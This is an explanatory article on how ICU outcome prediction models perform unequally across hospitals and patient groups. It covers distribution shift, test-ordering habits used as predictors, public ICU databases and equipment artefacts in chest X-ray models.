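# Fairness of clinical prediction models across hospitals: testing and correcting unequal performance in intensive care

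## ICU outcome prediction and what unequal performance across hospitals means

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that turns a patient's recorded data into a probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital. Many of these models are built with data from intensive care units (ICUs), which treat the most severely ill patients and monitor them closely enough to produce large amounts of data. A model often predicts less well at the hospital where it is tested or used (the target hospital) than at the hospital whose data trained it (the source hospital), and the loss can be greater for some groups of patients than for others. Researchers measure these losses, look for their causes in the patients, equipment and staff habits, and try to correct them.

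### What an ICU records

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) sorts ICU data into five kinds: demographics such as age and weight, vital signs, laboratory results, treatments, and auxiliary details such as the type of admission. These are recorded at very different rates. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a public database from 208 US hospitals. Bedside monitors take vital signs every minute, and the database keeps the median of each five minutes. It has heart rates for 96 percent of patients, but pressure inside the skull for fewer than 1 percent. Nurses usually chart their observations once an hour. Blood tests are done a few times a day, when somebody orders them, so laboratory records reflect the staff's decisions as well as the patient's condition.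 For example, a doctor who worries about a patient's kidneys will test them more often.

### What the models predict, and what for

Even death, seemingly the simplest outcome, has to be defined by where it occurs and over what period. In eICU, 5.4 percent of stays ended with death in the unit and 9.0 percent with death before the patient left the hospital. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, predicted death in the ICU once per stay, after the first 24 hours. They also predicted acute kidney injury and sepsis every hour, looking six hours ahead. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that shows in rising creatinine in the blood or falling urine output, and sepsis is organ failure triggered by an infection. Londschien and colleagues look 48 hours ahead for kidney injury and count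 only its most severe stage, so two models described as predicting kidney injury may predict rather different events.

Readmission, a return to the ICU after discharge from it, is harder to define from records because a second stay may be an emergency or a planned return after an operation. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, the documentation of a large Boston database, found no reliable way to tell these apart and left the choice to each investigator.

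The predictions serve two different purposes. One is to guide decisions about individual patients, such as whom to examine sooner, whom to treat more aggressively or, in a shortage, who gets a ventilator. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* examined score cutoffs like those that guidelines proposed for allocating ventilators during COVID-19. The other is to compare hospitals. APACHE IV, a widely used scoring system, estimates each patient's probability of death from the first 24 hours of data. The sum of these estimates over many patients is the expected number of deaths, which can be compared with the actual number.

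Suppose a model predicts 80 deaths among 1,000 patients and 100 occur. Someone comparing hospitals may read the excess as a sign of poor care, while someone who wants to use the model at the bedside may conclude that it underestimates risk at this hospital. The totals alone can't show which is right. A model that overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in another can also predict the total correctly, because the errors cancel, yet misdirect care in both groups. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, therefore set aside comparisons between hospitals and used measures suited to decisions about patients, where most questions of fairness between patient groups arise.

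### One patient's first day

Singh and colleagues used a simple model, so it is easy to follow how a patient's data lead to a flag. The model uses 14 features from SAPS II, an older severity score: 12 physiological measurements, age, and whether the patient was admitted for planned surgery.

Over 24 hours, a patient's systolic blood pressure is measured at 118, 96, 84 and 102. The model keeps only the worst value, 84. It also uses her lowest score, 11, on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness on which 15 is fully alert. Nobody orders a bilirubin test (a check on the liver), so the model uses the average value across patients. It then rescales each feature by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean worst blood pressure is 96 with a standard deviation of 20, hers becomes (84 − 96) / 20 = −0.6.

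Logistic regression multiplies each rescaled feature by a weight learned from past patients and adds the results to a constant. With invented weights, the sum might run:

log-odds of death = −2.9 (constant) + 0.25 (age) + 0.40 (consciousness) + 0.30 (blood pressure) + 0.40 (urea in the blood) + 0 (bilirubin, set to average) + 0.15 (the other nine features) = −1.4

risk = 1 / (1 + e^1.4) ≈ 0.20

The model flags a patient when her predicted risk of death passes a threshold, which Singh and colleagues set at the death rate of the target hospital. If that rate is 8 percent, the model flags this patient, whose risk is 20 percent, but it would not flag her at a threshold of 25 percent. Her bilirubin was not measured, so the program treated her liver function as average. At a hospital that tests everyone, a high result might have raised her predicted risk.

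### Four measures of performance

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose the outcome is death, and each pair contains one patient who died and one who survived. If the patient who died has the higher predicted risk in 80 of 100 pairs, the AUROC is 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving everyone's predicted risk doesn't change it.

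Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of 200 patients with a predicted 10 percent risk of death will die. If 30 die, the model underestimates risk at that level.

The calibration slope condenses part of this into one figure. The log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the slope is b in the fitted equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

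With a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent die at a rate of 75 percent, and patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent die at a rate of 25 percent. A slope below 1 thus means the predictions are too extreme, typically because the model fitted quirks of its training data. A slope of 1 is ideal but does not guarantee good calibration, because a model that predicts twice the true odds of death for every patient also has a slope of 1.

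The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model fails to flag at a chosen threshold. If 40 patients die and the model flagged 30 of them, the rate is 10/40, or 25 percent. Lowering the threshold reduces the rate but produces more false alarms.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the source and target hospitals in the patients, the measurements, the outcome rate or the relations among them. It means that the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the recorded measurements X and the outcome Y differs between the two hospitals.

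Patients may differ between hospitals. In the data of Rockenschaub and colleagues, surgical cases made up 72 percent of admissions of known type in Amsterdam and 19 percent in eICU. Such differences change P(X), the distribution of patient measurements. If patients with the same measurements have the same risk in both hospitals, P(Y | X) is unchanged, and a model that was accurate for every type of patient remains accurate. Problems arise when the hospital where the model was trained had few patients of the types common at the target hospital.

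The outcome rate P(Y) may also differ. In the 24-hour mortality task of Rockenschaub and colleagues, 5.5 percent of qualifying stays in eICU ended in death, compared with 15.8 percent in Amsterdam. *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets* (Sauer, Dam and colleagues, 2022) reports an ICU mortality of 9.9 percent for Amsterdam. Only about half of the Amsterdam stays qualified for the prediction task, so much of an apparent difference in mortality can depend on which patients a study includes.

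A third possibility is that hospitals measure the same quantity in different ways. Londschien and colleagues point to different hardware and software. For example, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC switched its ICU record system in 2008. Hospitals also take measurements at different frequencies. Sauer and colleagues found an average of 31.7 heart rate readings per hour in a database from Bern and 1.1 in MIMIC-IV. The highest heart rate of the day is then the maximum of about 760 readings in Bern and about 26 in Boston, and the maximum of more readings tends to be higher. Two identical patients could therefore have different "worst values" and different predicted risks.

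Finally, the relation between measurements and outcome, P(Y | X), may change. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They should have this effect at every hospital, but clinicians give them to severely ill patients, so their use is associated with a higher death rate in the records. The strength of that association depends on local prescribing. If one hospital starts vasopressors early and another uses them only as a last resort, the same entry in the record indicates a moderate risk at the first and a grave one at the second. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a similar problem with sepsis models. If a hospital's protocol requires a fixed set of tests whenever staff suspect infection, a model can learn to recognise the tests rather than the disease, and will do worse where the protocol differs.

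In practice these shifts occur together. Suppose planned admissions carry a 5 percent risk of death and emergencies 20 percent at every hospital. A hospital with 80 percent planned admissions then has a death rate of 8 percent, and one with 40 percent has a death rate of 14 percent. A model that predicts 5 and 20 percent remains correct for both groups at both hospitals. Singh and colleagues found statistically significant shifts between every pair of the ten hospitals they compared, so detecting a shift is not enough. An evaluation also needs to measure whether the shift makes predictions worse, and for whom.

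### Three different complaints

People who call a model "unfair across hospitals" may mean that it performs worse at hospital B than at hospital A, that it performs worse for one patient group than for another within a hospital, or that the difference between groups, the fairness gap, varies from hospital to hospital. The table shows invented false negative rates for two groups. Each group accounts for half of the deaths at each hospital.

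| Situation | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model worse at B, no gap between groups | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Same gap at both hospitals | 15% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Gap at B only | 20% | 20% | 15% | 25% |

In the top row, the model misses many more deaths at B than at A, but equally in both groups. In the middle row, both hospitals have an overall miss rate of 20 percent, and the model does worse for group 2 by the same amount at each. In the bottom row, the overall rate is again 20 percent at both, and a check by group at A finds nothing wrong, but at B the model misses a quarter of the deaths in group 2. Testing only at A, the source hospital, would miss this gap. A gap that varies between hospitals can also hurt different groups at different hospitals.

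A hospital's overall false negative rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the deaths. Two hospitals can therefore have the same overall rate but different gaps between groups. The overall rate can also differ between hospitals when the group rates are the same. Suppose the false negative rate is 15 percent for group 1 and 25 percent for group 2 at both hospital A and hospital B. If group 2 accounts for 50 percent of the deaths at A and 80 percent at B, the overall rate is 20 percent at A and 23 percent at B, so the model looks worse at B even though neither group's rate is higher there.

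Singh and colleagues found the same independence in real data when they compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with all others. Variation in the AUROC and calibration slope between hospitals did not capture the variation in the gaps between the two groups. Which group the gaps favoured also depended on the pair of hospitals. The grouping is coarse, as they acknowledge, and could hide differences among the three groups it combines.

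Comparing a model's performance between hospitals needs care, because outcomes are easier to predict for some hospitals' patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues report that a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU data and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital. A model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824, so the eICU model was a poor choice for Boston even though its AUROC was slightly higher there than on eICU.

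### The public ICU databases

Most of this research rests on a handful of databases that qualified researchers can obtain.

| Database | Place | Size | Years | Race or ethnicity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 200,859 stays | 2014–2015 | Yes | Pollard and colleagues |
| MIMIC-III | One hospital, Boston | Over 60,000 admissions | 2001–2012 | Yes | *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* |
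| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | The same Boston hospital | 94,458 stays | 2008–2022 | Yes | Johnson and colleagues |
| HiRID | One hospital, Bern | 33,586 stays | 2008–2016 | No | Londschien and colleagues |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | One hospital, Amsterdam | 23,106 admissions | 2003–2016 | No | Sauer and colleagues |

eICU is the only one of the five that allows a comparison among many hospitals. Its data come from a Philips telehealth service, through which remote staff help to watch ICU patients, and its hospitals are those that bought the service; only 19 of the 208 are teaching hospitals. Documentation is uneven. Pollard and colleagues found no records of drug infusions at 27 percent of the hospitals and no microbiology results at 89 percent. The two MIMIC databases share a hospital and overlap in time, so moving a model from one to the other mainly tests whether it survives the passage of years.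 Londschien and colleagues kept only the part of MIMIC-III from the older record system, to avoid counting patients twice. HiRID has the most frequent measurements but gives every admission a new patient number, which rules out studies of readmission.

Newer collections cover a wider range of hospitals and patients. Londschien and colleagues also use 28,150 stays at 12 hospitals around Chicago (NWICU, 2020–2022), 27,115 in Salzburg (SICdb, 2013–2021), 13,516 at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China (PICdb, 2010–2018), and 2,583 stays of patients with suspected infection in Zigong, China (2019–2020). *The CRITICAL Records Integrated Standardization Pipeline (CRISP)* (Luo and Li, 2025) describes CRITICAL, a dataset of 371,365 patients at four US institutions, with records from before, during and after intensive care. Its sites code the same clinical facts in different vocabularies, 30 in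 all. Only accredited US universities can apply for access, according to the CRITICAL Consortium's *DATA ACCESS* page.

*Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026) added data on 30,599 patients from one Brazilian hospital, including race where the hospital had recorded it. The first version lists only 46 deaths, far too few for research on mortality.

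The Bern and Amsterdam datasets lack race data, which limits what testing a US model on them can show. A test in Bern can show that a model performs worse there, overall or for women or older patients, but not whether it performs worse there for Black patients. US data include race, but some groups are small. eICU contains 3,270 stays by Asian patients, an average of 16 per hospital. At the database's overall death rate, that means one or two deaths per hospital, too few to estimate a false negative rate at a typical hospital.

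## Finding out how hospitals differ in patients and clinical practice

Before testing a model at several hospitals, an evaluator needs to list how the hospitals differ in their patients (the case mix) and in how staff admit, test, treat, discharge and record them (the practice pattern). Singh and colleagues found shifts between every pair of hospitals they compared, so an evaluator who looks for differences only after a model has failed is likely to find one, whether or not it caused the failure.

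### The patients

The inventory starts with counts of each hospital's patients by age, diagnosis, reason for admission and severity score, and by race and insurance where the hospital records them. Missing entries should be counted separately. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) covers 23,426 patients from MIMIC-III, including 14.7 percent with no recorded ethnicity. Among those with none recorded, 2.6 percent died in the first five days of their ICU stay, compared with 1.9 percent of the rest. An analysis by race that excludes them therefore leaves out a disproportionate share of these early deaths.

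Insurance is harder to compare. Londschien and colleagues trained their models on six databases, but only the two from Boston list the type of insurance. Shi and colleagues distinguished only between insured and uninsured patients, and 98.9 percent were insured, so comparing the two groups could reveal very little.

The evaluator should also note which patients each database leaves out. MIMIC-III includes newborns, whose normal heart rate would be abnormally high in an adult, while most of the other databases contain only adults.

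### Who reaches the ICU

The case mix of an ICU depends partly on its admission policy. *Risk of Death Influences Regional Variation in Intensive Care Unit Admission Rates* covers 15 million hospitalisations of older Americans. The share admitted to an ICU, standardised for age, sex, race and socioeconomic status, ranged from 8.2 to 49.3 percent across regions. *Mortality analysis among sepsis patients in and out of intensive care units* compares countries and reports 3.5 ICU beds per 100,000 people in the UK, 5 in Japan and 20 in the US, with higher average severity scores among Japanese ICU patients than American ones.

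Suppose two hospitals each have 100 severely ill patients, of whom 30 percent will die, and 200 moderately ill patients, of whom 5 percent will die. The first hospital has few ICU beds and admits only the severely ill, so its ICU death rate is 30 percent. The second admits all 300, of whom 40 die, a rate of about 13 percent. Their ICU databases look very different even though the hospitals have the same mix of patients and provide the same care.

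A model that measures severity well can cope with this difference. It has more trouble when doctors select patients using information that is missing from the model's data. *Variability of Intensive Care Admission Decisions for the Very Elderly* reports that French hospitals admitted only one in eight very old patients who met potential criteria for intensive care. Doctors considered how acutely ill the patients were and whether they had dementia, other illnesses or trouble with daily activities. A model limited to vital signs and blood tests has no information on dementia. An 88-year-old in an ICU that admits few such patients is probably more robust than one with the same measurements in an ICU that admits many, and so has a lower risk of death.

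The reason for admission can matter in the same way. *Hospital mortality of adults admitted to Intensive Care Units*, a European comparison, found that patients admitted only for observation had 40 percent lower odds of death than others, after adjustment for the SAPS II severity score and other factors. The odds were also 37 percent lower in hospitals with an intermediate care unit, which offers closer monitoring than an ordinary ward. The inventory should record how many patients come only for observation and where else the hospital could have sent them.

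### Treatment, discharge and the recording of outcomes

Treatment changes the measurements that a model uses. A normal blood pressure is more reassuring in a patient who is not on drugs to support it than in one on vasopressors. The evaluator should ask when staff usually start vasopressors, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, because a model trained elsewhere will have learned what those treatments indicate about a patient from hospitals with different practices.

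Most ICU deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, according to *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients*. *Variation in decisions to forgo life-sustaining therapies in US ICUs* (2014) examined such decisions for 269,002 patients in 153 units and found that they were more common for older patients, women, white patients and people who already had trouble with daily activities. The rates also varied substantially among the units, and a researcher at Penn Medicine thought that the culture of the ICU and the habits of its doctors probably played a major role. A model that predicts death therefore partly predicts whether staff and family will decide to forgo treatment, so its predictions are less reliable in units where they decide differently than in the units where it was developed.

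A hospital's discharge policy affects its in-hospital death rate, which falls if the hospital moves dying patients to nursing homes or hospices. *Hospital Factors Associated With Discharge Bias in ICU Performance Measurement* compared deaths in hospital with deaths within 30 days for 43,830 patients at 134 hospitals. The average risk-adjusted rates were 9.6 percent in hospital and 12.7 percent at 30 days. Depending on the hospital, the 30-day rate ranged from 1.3 percentage points below the in-hospital rate, where many patients died in hospital after day 30, to 6.6 points above it. Large hospitals had smaller differences between the two rates, so they looked worse than small ones when compared on in-hospital deaths. A model trained on in-hospital deaths at a hospital that discharges early may underestimate risk at one that keeps its patients longer.

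Readmission may depend even more on local rules. *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan* found that the risk of returning to the ICU could differ nearly twofold between similar patients at two randomly chosen hospitals. One possible reason is that hospitals use different criteria for discharge and readmission.

Finally, hospitals may record the same event differently. Diagnosis criteria vary, and so does the precision of billing codes. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* gives the example of a woman pregnant with twins, for whom one provider may choose a very specific code and another may not. Definitions based on measurements avoid billing codes, but they depend on testing. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure as low blood pressure, or treatment to raise it, together with a blood lactate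 above 2 mmol/l (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen). If nobody measures a patient's lactate, the researcher has to decide how to classify the patient, and a hospital that tests less may appear to have fewer cases.

### How a testing habit becomes a predictor

Suppose doctors at hospital A order a lactate test only when a patient worries them. The record then shows that a test was ordered and when, whatever the result. Researchers preparing the data for a model turn this information into features, such as the number of tests, the hours since the last one, or a missingness indicator, which is 1 if the patient has no result and 0 otherwise. Londschien and colleagues include missingness indicators in their models. If a model is trained on hospital A's data, where patients with a lactate result die more often, it predicts a higher risk for those patients.

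At hospital A, doctors order a lactate test for 300 of 1,000 patients. Of those tested, 75 (25 percent) die, compared with 35 (5 percent) of the 700 untested patients. A model that uses only whether a patient was tested, not the lactate value, predicts a 25 percent risk of death for tested patients and 5 percent for the rest. Its AUROC at hospital A is 0.71.

Hospital B has the same number of patients and deaths, but lactate is part of a routine morning panel there, so whether a patient has a result depends on the hour of arrival. The death rate is 11 percent among both tested and untested patients. If 300 patients happen to have the test, the model predicts 75 deaths among them and 35 among the others. The total of 110 is correct, but the predictions do not distinguish patients who die from those who survive (AUROC 0.5). At a third hospital, where every patient gets the test, the model would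 predict 250 deaths instead of 110.

An evaluator can calculate, for each important test at each hospital, the share of patients who had it and the death rates among patients who did and didn't have it. If these death rates differ sharply at the source hospital but not at the target hospital, a model that relies on whether the test was ordered is likely to do worse at the target.

Leaving out the missingness indicator doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Some programs store an unmeasured lactate as −1. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, point out that the lactate variable then shows exactly who was tested, because −1 appears only and always when nobody ordered the test. Filling in the average has a similar effect, since a flexible model can pick out a value that is identical in hundreds of patients. Analysts also can't work out afterwards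 how much of a prediction comes from lactate itself and how much from the decision to test, because they don't know the untested patients' lactate levels.

Practice can also change within a hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, gives the example of nurses who must tick a box for routine checks because their performance reviews depend on it. Once everyone ticks the box, the ticks no longer show which patients the nurses were worried about.

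Hripcsak and Albers had described health records as an indirect measure of the patient, shaped by the recording process. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tested this idea in *Biases in electronic health record data*, using 272 kinds of laboratory test and all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For each kind of test, they compared the result and the timing as predictors of whether the patient would be alive three years later.

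For white blood cell counts, the hour of the test was more informative about survival than the result. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4 percent survived, compared with 93.0 percent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 percent of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. The hour mattered because doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they believe a patient is seriously ill. Night-time tests also come mostly from patients staying in hospital, which explained part of the difference in survival but not all of it.

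Agniel and colleagues found that whether a test was ordered was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests typical of routine check-ups, they were less likely to die. When a test was ordered predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either improved the prediction.

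These models were deliberately simple, each covering one test, and most of the patients were not in intensive care. ICU patients have far more tests on a fixed schedule, so the hour of a test may be less informative about them. Agniel and colleagues did not try their models at other hospitals, but warned that the models might be useful only at the two hospitals where they built them.

### Whether observation patterns carry over to other hospitals

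Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this in intensive care. The task was to predict, 48 hours after admission to the ICU, whether a patient would die in hospital. Pike built several sets of features, each containing everything in the one before:

- R1, a snapshot with 42 features, mostly the latest value of each measurement.
- R2, with 326 features, which adds trajectories: how severe and how variable the measurements had been, and whether they were rising or falling.
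- R3, with 510 features, which adds observation patterns: how often and when staff took measurements.

A smaller set, R0, served as a baseline, and a larger one, R4, added little beyond R3. For tests on eICU, Pike dropped a few features from the sets because the databases recorded them too differently to compare.

Pike trained the models on data from 7,762 MIMIC-III patients recorded in MetaVision, the newer of the Boston hospital's two record systems. Pike then tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital, in MIMIC-IV, and on 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in eICU.

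The main measure was log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. If the predicted risk is p, the loss is −ln(p) for a patient who dies and −ln(1 − p) for one who survives. A prediction of 20 percent gives a loss of 1.61 if the patient dies and 0.22 if the patient survives. A model's log loss is the average loss over all patients, and lower is better.

Adding trajectories (moving from R1 to R2) reduced log loss by 0.01355 in MIMIC-IV and by 0.01446 in eICU, or nearly 5 percent in each. In eICU, the AUROC rose from 0.790 to 0.819. R2 did better than R1 at 91 percent of the 79 eICU hospitals with enough patients and deaths for a fair comparison.

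Observation patterns were less dependable. The table shows the change in log loss from R2 to R3, so a negative number means observation patterns helped.

| Training data | Test data | Change in log loss, R2 to R3 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaVision | MIMIC-IV | −0.00564 |
| MetaVision | eICU, each patient counted equally | +0.00106 |
| MetaVision | eICU, each hospital counted equally | +0.00341 |
| eICU | Other eICU hospitals | −0.00402 |
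| eICU | MetaVision | −0.00541 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | −0.00381 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the second row runs from −0.00087 to +0.00355, so the patterns may have slightly improved or worsened performance. In the third row, the interval excludes zero, and the patterns worsened performance. Because counting hospitals equally gives small hospitals more influence, this result suggests that performance worsened more at small hospitals. Even among the 79 larger hospitals, R3 beat R2 at only 57 percent.

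Comparing the patients' ages and death rates would not have revealed this. The median age was 66 in both the MetaVision and eICU groups, and 12.9 percent of MetaVision patients and 12.3 percent of eICU patients died.

The last three rows show that observation patterns contain useful information in eICU and that a model trained there can use it in Boston. The number of training patients doesn't explain the contrast. When Pike cut the eICU training data to 7,762 patients, the patterns still helped in Boston, and when Pike added the MIMIC-IV patients to the Boston training data, the patterns still gave no clear benefit in eICU. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals with different habits teaches a model which patterns are informative in general. This is plausible, but eICU also differs from the Boston data in its patients and definitions, so the experiment can't show that the variety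 of hospitals is the reason.

#### The timing of measurements

Staff can take the same number of measurements at different times. To isolate the effect of timing, Pike deleted about three quarters of each eICU patient's measurements and varied only which ones remained. Keeping measurements spread over the whole 48 hours, instead of a random selection, reduced log loss by 0.00721 for R2 and by 0.04324 for R3, six times as much. Deleting measurements from the final 12 hours was worse than deleting the same number at random, and the damage was 0.02401 greater for R3 than for R2.

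A hospital that records vital signs in bursts could therefore get much worse predictions from R3 than one that records the same number at regular intervals. An inventory that lists only the average number of measurements per day would not show this difference. Pike acknowledges that the experiment has limits. Measurements differ in how much they reveal about a patient's condition, and staff don't skip them at random, since they may take fewer when a patient seems stable.

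#### Adapting to fewer measurements

Pike also tested whether a model could recover when a hospital measures less, using different eICU hospitals for training and testing. The table again shows the change in log loss from R2 to R3.

| Measurements available at the test hospitals | No adaptation | Recalibrated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.00402 | – | – |
| 50 percent | −0.00067 | −0.00228 | −0.00375 |
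| 25 percent | +0.00497 | −0.00021 | −0.00413 |
| All but the last 12 hours | +0.01795 | +0.00778 | – |

Retraining on records with the same share of measurements as the test records almost completely restored the advantage of observation patterns. The patterns had failed because training and testing conditions differed, not simply because measurements were scarce. However, the retrained R3 models did worse on complete records, by 0.00354 after training with half of the measurements and by 0.01753 with a quarter. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without retraining, worked with half of the measurements, but its results were inconclusive with a quarter. It did not make up for the loss of the last 12 hours of data.

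Another approach combined the predictions of the R2 and R3 models from Boston, using 10,909 separate eICU patients to set the weight of each. This did better than recalibrating R3 alone. The weight on R3 fell from 0.498 with complete records to 0.257 with half of the measurements and 0.091 with a quarter. An evaluator who finds that a target hospital measures much less than the source could start with R2, or give R3 little weight until local data justify more.

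### How uneven practice can produce a fairness gap

Pike did not test fairness between patient groups. The results show that a model can depend on staff habits, but this creates a fairness gap only if those habits, or what they indicate, differ between groups.

Suppose a model flags patients as likely to die if staff ordered a lactate test. At hospital A, staff order the test for 80 percent of the patients who will die, in both group 1 and group 2, so the false negative rate is 20 percent in each group. At hospital B, staff order it for 80 percent of such patients in group 1 but only 65 percent in group 2, perhaps because of language barriers or because they take some patients' complaints less seriously. The false negative rates at hospital B are therefore 20 and 35 percent, a fairness gap of 15 percentage points, although the model is the same and the patients are equally ill.

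A real model would also use the patients' measurements, which would usually narrow such a gap. But uneven monitoring can distort the measurements too. If nurses record blood pressure less often in one group, they are more likely to miss its lowest point, and a model that uses the day's worst value will then underestimate those patients' risk.

Shi and colleagues measured such differences in the first 24 hours of intensive care in Boston. They adjusted for severity scores, age, sex, insurance and other characteristics. The adjusted numbers of recorded measurements were:

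| Measurement | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| Blood oxygen, by sensor | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| Temperature | 11.7 | 9.7 |

Hispanic patients also had fewer blood pressure readings, 32.4 on average. The frequency of laboratory tests did not differ consistently by race. Older patients had less frequent laboratory tests but more frequent checks of most vital signs.

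The same study shows that a model could use these differences. A model given only the frequency of measurements and the gaps in the record predicted death in the ICU within 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76. The measured values alone gave 0.85, and both together gave 0.86, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Leaving out the patterns would therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly here.

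Shi and colleagues interpret the differences as signs of implicit bias, but they could also reflect differences in the patients' condition that the severity scores miss. The counts also depend on when nurses confirmed the readings in the record. The study establishes one condition for a fairness gap, but it did not test whether less frequent measurement led a model to miss more deaths among Black patients.

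The direction of the difference can vary with the test, even at the same hospital. *Potential source of bias in AI models* examined 15,601 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients had slightly higher odds of a lactate test on the first day than white patients (odds ratio 1.19). Women had 6 percent fewer repeat tests than men, privately insured patients had 7 percent more than others, and patients with planned admissions had 70 percent more. An earlier version with the same title also reports that non-white patients received more fluids on the first day than white patients (median 2,060 ml versus 1,690 ml). These figures are unadjusted, and the database doesn't include fluids given before the ICU.

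Larger differences appear outside intensive care. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* reports the share of hospital encounters in which patients had at least one arterial blood gas test, which measures oxygen directly in blood from an artery. The share was 5.6 percent for White patients, 3.4 percent for Asian patients, 2.8 percent for Black patients and 1.9 percent for Hispanic patients. After the first test, the groups had further tests at similar rates. The evaluator should therefore count first tests and repeat tests separately for each patient group at each hospital.

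### Why the records are not enough

Records can show that two hospitals differ without showing whether the patients or the care is responsible. Shahin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. Sepsis affects 30 percent of patients at one hospital and 70 percent at another. At both hospitals, a program flags 90 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it. The death rates are also the same at both, at 80 percent for patients with sepsis and 20 percent for those without it.

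Of 1,000 patients at the first hospital, the program flags 270 who have sepsis and 70 who don't. Of these 340 patients, 230 die, or 67.6 percent. At the second hospital, it flags 630 who have sepsis and 30 who don't, and 510 of these 660 die, or 77.3 percent. Sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals, but flagged patients are 9.6 percentage points more likely to die at the second because a larger share of them have sepsis.

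Based on the flags and deaths alone, worse care at the second hospital could also explain the figures. More records of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. The evaluator therefore also needs to read written protocols and talk to staff, who can say which tests are routine and which they order out of concern. Tests that every hospital performs on every patient are especially useful, because they are done whether or not a doctor is worried.

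The table lists what to record at each hospital and the kind of shift each item can reveal. X stands for the patients' measurements and Y for the outcome.

| Item | What to record | Shift it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Age, race, insurance, diagnoses and severity, with the share missing | P(X) |
| Admission | Share of hospital patients sent to the ICU, planned and observation-only stays, grounds for refusal | P(X) and P(Y); also P(Y \| X) if the grounds are not in the data |
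| Testing | Frequency and timing by patient group, which tests are routine, death rates with and without each test | Measurement; P(Y \| X) |
| Treatment | When staff start vasopressors, ventilation and dialysis | P(X) and P(Y \| X) |
| End-of-life care | Share of deaths that follow a decision to limit treatment, by patient group | P(Y) and P(Y \| X) |
| Discharge | Deaths in hospital and within 30 days, criteria for discharge and readmission | P(Y) and P(Y \| X) |
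| Outcome coding | Diagnosis criteria, billing habits, tests that the definition requires | P(Y) and P(Y \| X), through a different definition of Y |

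## Checking scanners, monitors and record systems

Equipment can affect a prediction by recording a wrong value, as some blood oxygen sensors do on dark skin. It may also leave traces in the data that identify the hospital or ward, which a model can use in place of signs of disease. The record system determines which values are available to the model and in what form. Test-ordering habits can have similar effects, but an evaluator can often check equipment separately, sometimes against a more accurate instrument.

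### Scanners that identify the hospital

Most of the evidence on equipment comes from X-ray images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on other images from both places and on images from Indiana, none of which were used in training. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 percent of images at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. The table shows the AUROC of each network.

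| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals looked excellent on the pooled test images, but within each hospital it did only about as well as a network trained on that hospital's images alone. Much of the pooled result came from telling the hospitals apart. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

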